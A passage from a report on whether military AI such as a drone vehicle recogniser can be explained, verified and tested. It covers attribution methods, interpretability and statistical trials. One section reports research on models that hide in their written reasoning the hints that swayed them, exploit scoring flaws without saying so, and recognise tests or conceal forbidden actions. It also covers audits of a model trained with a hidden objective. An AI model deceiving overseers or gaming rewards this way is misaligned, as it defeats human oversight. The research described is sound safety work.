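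Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tables, but no method did on images. However, the image tests treated single pixels as inputs, and an engineer would rather know about a patch of pixels, such as one that covers a turret. Results on such patches might be better, although the theorem also covers groups of inputs.

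The gradient can still reliably show whether a small enough change to an input matters. For larger changes, an engineer can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs and watch the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to discover, with over 90 per cent probability, whether a model is sensitive to a watermark of ten pixels, provided that its output cannot change faster than its inputs. By their formula, testing a single pixel would take only about five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so an engineer cannot search a whole picture this way without some idea of where to look.

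*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns inputs that vary together, as tank tracks and churned ground do in many photographs. Two networks may be equally accurate although one relies mainly on the tracks and the other on the ground. A faithful ranking of the inputs by importance would differ between the two networks, so any ranking that stays the same for both must be unfaithful to one of them or leave tracks and ground unranked relative to each other. The paper proves this in four lines and also checks the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

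If retraining has made the network rely on the ground instead of the tracks, a good explanation method should give a new ranking, so this theorem is less damaging to explanation than it may seem.

### Explanations that come with a proof

Logic-based methods avoid approximation. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take within their permitted ranges. Removing any input from the set would break the guarantee. If vibration and hours since overhaul form such a set for the prediction "this engine will fail", no permitted oil temperature could have changed the prediction.

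A program finds the set by elimination. It fixes every input at its actual value, then frees one and uses a solver, a program for logical and numerical constraints, to check whether any permitted value would change the output. If none would, the input stays free; otherwise the program fixes it again. It then tests the next input in the same way. For Model A, the result is heat and outline together. For Model B, the result is outline alone if the program tests heat first, and heat alone if it tests outline first. An output can thus have several correct explanations, as *Slice and Explain* (2026) also notes.

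The amount of computation the solver must do limits the method. In a common kind of neural network, each unit passes on its sum if the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. To prove that an output cannot change, the solver has to account for every possible combination of these two states across the units. Forty units whose state is uncertain have about a trillion combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but not always enough, and the program needs a new proof for each input it tries to free. For large networks, the calculation becomes intractable.

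Research in 2026 has extended this limit. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* simplifies the solver's problem by bounding the values that units can take. *FAME* replaces exact reasoning with abstract interpretation, which works with safe over-estimates of what the network might do. It produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures. A drone frame of 1,920 by 1,080 has about 2,000 times as many pixels.

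Even with a faster solver, the result might not help an investigator. A list of several thousand pixels that together guarantee the label "tank" does not show whether they matter because of the turret or the snow. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the usual explanations give a separate range for each input, so they cannot express a relation between inputs, such as that the engine must be hotter than the ground. They also apply only to the particular case. The paper proposes explanations without this restriction that are still provably correct.

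A ministry could reasonably ask for proofs of this kind for a small network that predicts engine failures from a dozen measurements, but not yet for the vehicle recogniser.

### Checking a method against one question

Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept most of these results, because few claim that one map explains everything. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging, validation and verification. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend choosing a precise question and then looking for a method to answer it. This position is harder to dismiss than a general claim that explanations are faithful, because people can test whether a method answers a precise question.

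One way to test whether an explanation method reports what a model did is to apply it to a model whose workings are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable models to classify reviews of books and DVDs, using at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the words that mattered. This is good evidence about simple models of text, but it is an assumption that the result extends to deep networks for images.

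Another way to test an explanation method is to plant a fault in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its outputs, first without explanations and then with LIME's highlighted patches. The number of students who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same pictures twice, since there was no control group that saw them again without explanations. The result is still relevant here because a winter exercise could produce almost exactly this fault in the vehicle recogniser.

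A ministry could measure this. Engineers might train 20 recognisers on data in which most tanks stand in snow, and 20 on balanced data. They should confirm, by changing the backgrounds, that the first 20 rely on snow. Assessors who do not know which recognisers have this fault would then try to identify them from the maps alone. If they flag 18 of the 20 faulty recognisers and two of the 20 sound ones, the ministry knows roughly how often the method finds this fault and how often it raises a false alarm.

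Such a result would give the maps a defined role in the assurance case. It would apply only to the kind of cue tested, and the engineers would have to repeat the experiment for a different type of network. The experiment also tests the maps only on faults that the engineers think to plant.

In 2021 Delseny and colleagues, the French industrial group, wrote that there were still no concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct. Planting faults in a model and checking whether the explanations reveal them partly fills that gap for faults that engineers can foresee. After an accident, an investigator has to deal with a fault that engineers did not foresee, and the explanation maps can then only suggest which edits to the stored frame to try first.

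## How far the workings of large neural networks can be read

If investigators could follow a network's calculation, they would not have to guess which part of a stored frame to edit first. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to read such calculations. In recent years they have mostly studied large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. They can now trace parts of some calculations in these models, but rarely a whole one.

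### Why one unit rarely has one meaning

The earliest results came from image networks and were encouraging. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes units that detect wheels and units that detect cars. Researchers could also see how these units were connected. The car detector responds to active wheel detectors below the car, together with other visual signals. If the vehicle recogniser had a "tank" unit that drew on track and turret units in this way, an engineer could tell an investigator much of what they want to know.

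Most units are harder to name. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described one in an image network that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's researchers found that the vast majority of units in language models also responded to unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern spread across several units.

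For example, two units are enough for three concepts. Suppose one layer of the recogniser had only two units, whose values could be positive or negative, and training had produced these patterns:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Turret | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Snow | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure a concept, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the concept's number for that unit and adds the results. A picture that shows only a turret sets the units to 1 and 0. The turret scores 1, while the red cross and snow score −0.5 each, which the network can treat as absent. A turret in snow sets the units to 0.5 and −0.87, so the turret and snow each score about 0.5, which is weaker but still readable. If all three are present, the patterns cancel out, so every score is zero.

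The arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But an engineer who watched only the first unit would see its activation rise for turrets and fall for snow and for red crosses, and so could not label it with a single concept.

### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts the activity of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the original activity from the list. In its basic form, training minimises

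(original activity − rebuilt activity)² + λ × sum of the feature values

The first term penalises lost information. The second pushes most features to zero for any input, and a larger λ leaves fewer active. In the two-unit example, a successful autoencoder would have one feature for each of the three patterns, and a tank in snow would activate two of them.

The autoencoder learns its features without labelled concepts, so researchers name each feature afterwards from the inputs that activate it most, often with the help of another AI model. They can test a name by turning the feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

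Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent. An assurer who searches the list for a misleading cue may miss it because nobody has isolated that feature yet.

### One answer traced from input to output

An attribution graph shows which features raised or lowered which later ones, from the words of a prompt to the output. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They first replaced part of the model with a trained substitute that gives similar results but works through sparse features. For each prompt, a program then calculated how much every active feature contributed to later ones and removed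 the weak links. The researchers manually grouped features with similar meanings.

In one example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph showed an intermediate step, so the model had not simply memorised that Dallas and Austin go together. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that prompt the model to name a capital city. Together these raised the score for "Austin". A weaker link also ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the two-step route and a plain association.

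Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph by suppressing the Texas features and inserting the activity for California, taken from a different prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". With Georgia's activity instead, it answered "Atlanta". This is much stronger evidence than a list of important words, because the researchers changed one step inside the calculation and predicted the result. Engineers could try the same on the vehicle recogniser by replacing "snow" with "grass" inside the network, which would avoid the seams left by editing a picture.

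The researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graph covers only part of the calculation, because the substitute does not match the model exactly and some activity belongs to no known feature. The graph also does not show why the model drew on certain earlier words and ignored others. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

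A success rate of one in four is useful in research, where people can try another prompt when the first yields nothing, but an accident investigator has only one incident to work on. If that incident resembles the researchers' prompts, the chance of a satisfying explanation is about a quarter. The chance is probably lower for long or unusual inputs, which are the most likely to cause accidents.

### Hopes and setbacks

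These results made Amodei optimistic. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the eventual tool to a medical scanner and said he would bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years, but he worried that AI might become extremely powerful before then.

Google DeepMind had published less encouraging results a month earlier, in a post titled *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a layer's raw activity, fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of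 request. Detectors built from about 20 autoencoder features learned the training examples but did clearly worse on the new kinds.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also found that, across many datasets, adding autoencoders to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement, though autoencoders sometimes outperformed the simpler methods on a single dataset. Simple methods achieved similar results in finding spurious correlations (tanks in snow would be an example), a task for which autoencoders had at first looked promising.

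These comparisons count against using autoencoders as detectors, but autoencoders have other uses. They may find concepts that nobody thought to label, which a probe cannot do. If a probe detects snow in the recogniser's activity, that shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the recogniser uses it, engineers still have to change that information and see whether the recogniser's output label changes.

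A more basic doubt is whether the features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders with random baselines, much as other researchers tested saliency maps by scrambling a network's weights. If people find the features of a partly random autoencoder just as meaningful, a feature's apparent meaning is little evidence that the network uses it. An assurer should therefore give more weight to an experiment like the California one than to a persuasive feature name.

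### Why finding a circuit is hard

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a given behaviour. The obvious way to find the smallest one is to switch off every possible combination of units and check whether the remaining units still produce the behaviour. A network with only 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ such combinations, a number with 31 digits.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied whether a cleverer search could avoid this. They proved that many versions of the problem are intractable even for plain layered networks, and that many of these are also intractable to approximate well. Some more modest questions about circuits can be answered efficiently. Like the results on calculating exact SHAP scores, the proofs concern the hardest cases, so a particular trained network may be easier.

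Practical programs give up the guarantee for speed. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents one called CircuitLasso, which infers the connections statistically, whereas established methods intervene in the network. By the paper's formula, the computation grows with L × (L − 1), where L is the number of places in the network to examine. Going from 10 places to 100 therefore multiplies the work by 110, which is still feasible.

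Such programs can find a circuit without showing that it is the only one. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this as perhaps the greatest challenge in the field, since different ways of analysing the same behaviour can produce different circuits. It adds that some methods can only confirm an algorithm the researcher specified beforehand. Two experts at an inquiry into a strike might therefore present different circuits that each reproduce the same mistaken output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks circuits with provable guarantees, which could settle some of these disputes.

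### Networks trained to be legible

Another option is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had very few connections for a person to follow.

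The team wrote 20 simple tests in which the model had to choose between two continuations of a program. For each test, they deleted as many parts of the model as they could, by freezing each part at its average value, while keeping performance at a set level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the team instead deleted only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

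One circuit determines whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later step uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, so that the closing mark matches.

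The circuit for square brackets was more revealing. In this test the model has to decide whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. The circuit detects every opening bracket, averages the result over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The numbers here are illustrative, with a threshold of 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets ÷ length | Average | Prediction |
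|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 ÷ 10 | 0.10 | One bracket, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 ÷ 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 ÷ 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 ÷ 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. Very long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. A weapons reviewer would want warning of such errors before a system enters service.

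Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. For a model of fixed size, increasing sparsity makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and hope at best to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

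The evidence also covers a narrow range of behaviour. The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, which was not true of the ordinary models it examined.

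For models that already exist, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse counterpart to an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate the activity of one into that of the other. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second experiment, on colons, had a weaker effect. The team calls these results preliminary but suggests that a sparse counterpart for one narrow, important task could support a safety case.

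### Language models that state their reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a commander or investigator can read it without special tools. This text would be the most convenient explanation of a model's answer if it accurately reflected how the model reached that answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case in which a model's explanation of its calculation did not match how it had calculated. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and the two together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

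Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint to one of the answers. The hint might be a remark that a professor favours answer C, or a note claiming that the answer was obtained through unauthorised access to a system. If a model switched from B to C after a hint to C, the hint had very probably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

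| Model | Mentioned the hint, all kinds | Mentioned the hint about unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 19% |

In most cases, then, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for C that left out the real cause. The models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, and their reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so length and detail are not signs of honesty. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them score points by giving wrong answers. The models used the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most tasks they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

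One objection is that a model can follow a simple hint without having to write anything down. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it leaves out such a hint. When they made the hints complicated enough that a model had to work through them, the work nearly always appeared in the text. On this view, a supervisor has a good chance of noticing a long, complicated plan in a model's reasoning but could easily miss a small bias, such as a preference for whatever answer the user seems to want.

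Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and justified it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did this less often but were not entirely faithful either.

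Research in 2026 has added detail but has not settled how far a model's workings can be read. *Reasoning theater*, by Siddharth Boppana and colleagues, found that on easy questions researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity long before the text revealed it, while on hard questions the written steps contributed more to the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how easily a reader can supervise a model from its text. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors, and model families differ sharply in this respect.

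A model's final answer may disclose less than the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap in models whose weights are public, and *Lie to Me* cites a separate study in which the internal reasoning was possibly more faithful than the visible output. A force that uses a language model to summarise intelligence should therefore log the full reasoning text if the supplier provides it. An investigator could use this text for leads, but should test any cause it mentions by changing that item in the input and rerunning the model.

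### Interpretability in release decisions

Anthropic now uses these methods when it decides whether a model is safe to deploy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has a long section on the model's internal activity, which covers destructive actions, attempts to cover up wrongdoing, and signs that the model recognises a test without mentioning it. For the first time, the company also held a 24-hour alignment review to check an early version for harmful behaviour before allowing staff to use it widely. According to *Section 4a*, a set of third-party notes on the card, the review team included interpretability specialists.

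According to the same notes, these methods regularly revealed internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment during forbidden actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed none. This is the best reason so far to look inside a model whose reasoning people can already read. However, Anthropic withheld the model from general use largely because behavioural tests had shown that it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The internal findings did not determine that decision.

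Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised much like an assurance case. It argues from eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The report also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so observed behaviour changed the rating here as well.

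Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

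If confidence rests mainly on a model not being capable enough to do great harm, it weakens with each more capable version. The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without examining the models. But the review is still a poor sign for Amodei's goal for 2027, because a method that reliably detected most problems would have given the reviewers firmer grounds for confidence.

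### What a defence ministry could check for itself

A ministry often knows less about a language model than these reviewers did. It may only be able to send prompts and read the replies, but autoencoders and attribution graphs require access to the model's weights.

A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues suggests that access to a model's weights and training data helps auditors find hidden faults. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only send prompts, failed. The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, but an assurer could ask a supplier to repeat this kind of trial, with a cleared official choosing the fault to plant.

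Even privileged access has limits if the maker controls what the assessor may publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR far more information than it had given for the risk review. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed, but readers cannot check the reasoning. A ministry that commissions such an assessment should ensure that its own cleared staff can read the unredacted version.

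Company documents are a weak substitute for access to the models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about safety that an outsider could verify or refute. When a company reports good results on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on that test. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research centre Simula assessed how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's documents were, but did not evaluate the models.

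A ministry can avoid part of the problem by running a model with public weights on its own computers. Its engineers could then fit probes, trace features and rerun an incident, and nobody could change the model without their knowledge. They would still face the one-in-four success rate and would rarely have the training data. No current method would let them certify that a large language model is free of hidden faults, so its safety has to depend on tests and on strict limits on what its output can trigger.

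### Small vision networks

The vehicle recogniser is an easier case than a large language model. It has tens of millions of weights rather than billions, and it chooses among a handful of labels. The ministry may also own the weights and the training pictures. Engineers can answer a narrow question, such as whether snow raises the "tank" score, without understanding the whole network.

In other respects the recogniser is harder to read, because it doesn't write out any reasoning and most of the recent tools were built for text. Neither the one-in-four figure nor OpenAI's circuits show how well the same methods would work on drone images. The wheel and car detectors show that some circuits in vision networks are readable, but the circuit behind a particular wrong label may not be one of them.

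A defence project might be able to afford to train a legible recogniser. If OpenAI's ratio held for images, a network that costs £500 to train would cost £50,000 to £500,000 in sparse form. Speed is the greater obstacle, because a label that now takes a hundredth of a second would take one to ten seconds. The force could keep the ordinary network on the drone and study a sparse version in the laboratory. Engineers would then have to show that the sparse version matches the drone's network, for example by turning "snow" down in the sparse version and checking that the drone's network changes its label as predicted.

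## How much confidence testing can give without explanation

When engineers cannot trace how a recogniser reached its labels, a ministry has to rely mainly on trials, which British policy allows. The confidence trials can give depends on how rare failures must be and how closely the trials resemble the operation.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the recogniser mistakes a share p of ambulances for military vehicles. The chance that it labels n ambulances without such a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p choose n so that a recogniser with rate p would pass only one time in twenty:

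(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed if one mistake occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,000 |

Each ambulance counts as one trial here, so on a road where one vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, testers would have to film about 600,000 vehicles to get 3,000 trials. They will probably stage most of the ambulance trials, and staged ambulances may be cleaner and easier to see than real ones.

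A good recogniser can easily fail such a trial. If its true error rate is 1 in 3,000, it has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 attempts. The developers will then want to retrain it and try again, which gives bad versions more chances to pass. A version with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, so if ten successive versions all have that rate, there is a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one passes.

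### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats trials as independent. At ten frames a second, 3,000 frames amount to five minutes of video, which might show the same two ambulances throughout. Testers should count separate vehicles, sites and days.

The trials must also resemble what the recogniser will meet in service. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a network trained on German road signs correctly classified 96.45 per cent of German test signs. Testing it on more German signs would not have revealed that its accuracy fell to 88.17 per cent on Belgian signs and 81.50 per cent on Chinese ones, even though the foreign test sets included only types of sign that Germany also has.

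Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a weapon trained on many landscapes may still underperform in the tropics if it is validated only in temperate Europe. Each time developers adjust the system to improve its European results, they may unknowingly make it worse elsewhere.

An enemy can make the error rate measured in a trial almost meaningless. Suppose a certain pattern of mud makes the recogniser label a tank as a lorry, and the pattern appears by chance on one tank in 100,000. In a trial with 30,000 tanks, there is about a three in four chance that none of them has the pattern. An enemy who discovers it can paint it on every tank, and the recogniser will then mislabel them all.

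The count restarts after each retraining, so a force that retrains the recogniser every month must test it on 3,000 new ambulances every month to support the same claim. Kapusta and colleagues accept that testing may require more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

Learning theory offers little help. One theorem limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Delseny and colleagues estimate that holding that gap to about 1 in 100,000 for a typical deep network would take about 10¹⁵ training examples. Testing a model on pictures it wasn't trained on requires far fewer examples, but both methods assume that the new data come from the same source as the old. In 2021 Delseny and colleagues saw no existing way to link error rates on a dataset to error rates in operation.

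### Very low failure rates

A low error rate per picture can still mean frequent errors. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to recognise one obstacle in 1,000. If it meets an obstacle every minute in a city, it fails about once every 17 hours. If 200 drones each label 50 vehicles a day, they produce 10,000 labels, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 means about one error a day. Reducing that to one error every hundred days would require a rate of one in a million, and demonstrating that rate would take about three million trials without an error.

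Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, gave the classic statement of this limit on testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered flight software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a single failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

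Fixing faults as they appear does not remove the limit. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, reaching the target would take 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

They allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs in service and that testers can run much faster than real time. The recogniser seems to qualify, since a computer that takes a hundredth of a second per picture could label three million in about eight hours. But someone would first have to take three million suitable pictures and establish what each one shows. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends statistical testing, acknowledges that ultra-high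 reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Engineers can combine two recognisers and report a military vehicle only when both agree, but testing each one separately does not show how often both will be wrong. If each mistakes one ambulance in 100 for a military vehicle, both will be wrong on one in 10,000 only if their mistakes are unrelated. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can show by experiment that separately written conventional programs fail independently at such low rates. Independence is even harder to assume for two networks trained on the same pictures, because they could easily learn the same shortcut.

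### Shortcuts that ordinary tests miss

Medicine offers a well-documented example of a shortcut. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent from the other. On new X-rays from the same two systems, the network ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93 per cent of the time. On X-rays from a third system, the figure fell to 82 per cent.

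The researchers found that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Heatmaps showed that it relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. A model that recognised the hospital could therefore score well without detecting any sign of disease. Testing on the third system's X-rays revealed the loss of accuracy, and the heatmaps helped to explain it.

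The US Air Force had a similar experience with an experimental target recogniser, described in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had done well on a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time. The testers found this weakness without any explanation of the network. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed at once, so engineers could not tell from this result alone which change caused the errors. To find out, they would need an explanation, or further trials that changed one thing at a time.

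Sometimes an explanation reveals a fault that the standard test missed. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a program that recognised horses in a widely used collection of photographs. Heatmaps showed that it relied on a photographer's copyright tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the tag appeared in them too and the program scored well. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the program labelled it a horse. Horse photographs from another source would also have exposed the fault, but nobody had a reason to collect them.

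Testing on fresh data may even confirm a mistake. In the 1990s researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A readable model learned that asthma lowered the risk. More asthma patients survived because doctors considered them so vulnerable that they often put them straight into intensive care. New records from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, so the model would have passed the test. The researchers noticed the rule because they could read it. They then decided against using a more accurate neural network, which might have learned the same rule.

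A military equivalent would be a program that learns from past patrols which roads are safe. If commanders had always sent heavily armed convoys down the most dangerous road, few convoys may have been attacked there, and the program would then recommend that road to an unarmed ambulance. More testing on past patrols would not correct this error.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Shortcuts also make it hard to choose between models. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained sets of networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Networks that detected eye disease scored almost the same on images from the types of camera used in training, but their scores varied much more on images from a new type. The researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the test score don't determine which of many possible models training will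 produce.

Suppose a supplier offers five versions of the vehicle recogniser that are all 95 per cent accurate, but some of them are right for the wrong reasons, as Boothby feared. The ministry can still tell them apart without reading their weights by testing all five on pictures taken with a new camera or in a new season, or on pictures with the background replaced.

This is often cheaper than explaining five networks, but the testers must think of the right conditions, which heatmaps can help to suggest.

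### Proving a property for every input

A test checks one input at a time. Formal verification proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated range, without requiring an explanation of why it does. For example, it can prove that a network will still label an image "ambulance" if the brightness of each pixel changes by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that the leading verification tools calculate the range of values that each part of the network can produce. Suppose two inputs, x and y, lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes x + y and another x − y, so each result lies between −2 and 2. A third unit adds them. If a tool treats the first two results as unrelated, it concludes that their sum lies between −4 and 4, so it cannot prove that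 the output stays below 3. The output does stay below 3, because the sum is 2x, which lies between −2 and 2.

Better tools track how each unit depends on the original inputs. When the range is still too wide, they split the problem into smaller cases until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time. As with logic-based explanations, the number of cases can become unmanageable. Memory is another limit, because standard tools must fit the network and their own calculations in the memory of a single graphics processor.

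In the main part of the 2026 competition, the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The table gives its results on five sets of questions.

| Network | Size | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 parameters | The advice obeys set rules across ranges of flight conditions | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
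| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | The estimate responds sensibly when sensor readings change | 45 proved, 17 refuted |
| Classifier for ordinary photographs | 138 million parameters | The label survives changes to chosen pixels | 18 proved |
| Simplified object detector | Pictures of 52 by 52 pixels | The network still finds the object after small changes | 66 proved, 6 undecided |
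| Road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The label survives small changes to every pixel | 36 refuted, 9 undecided |

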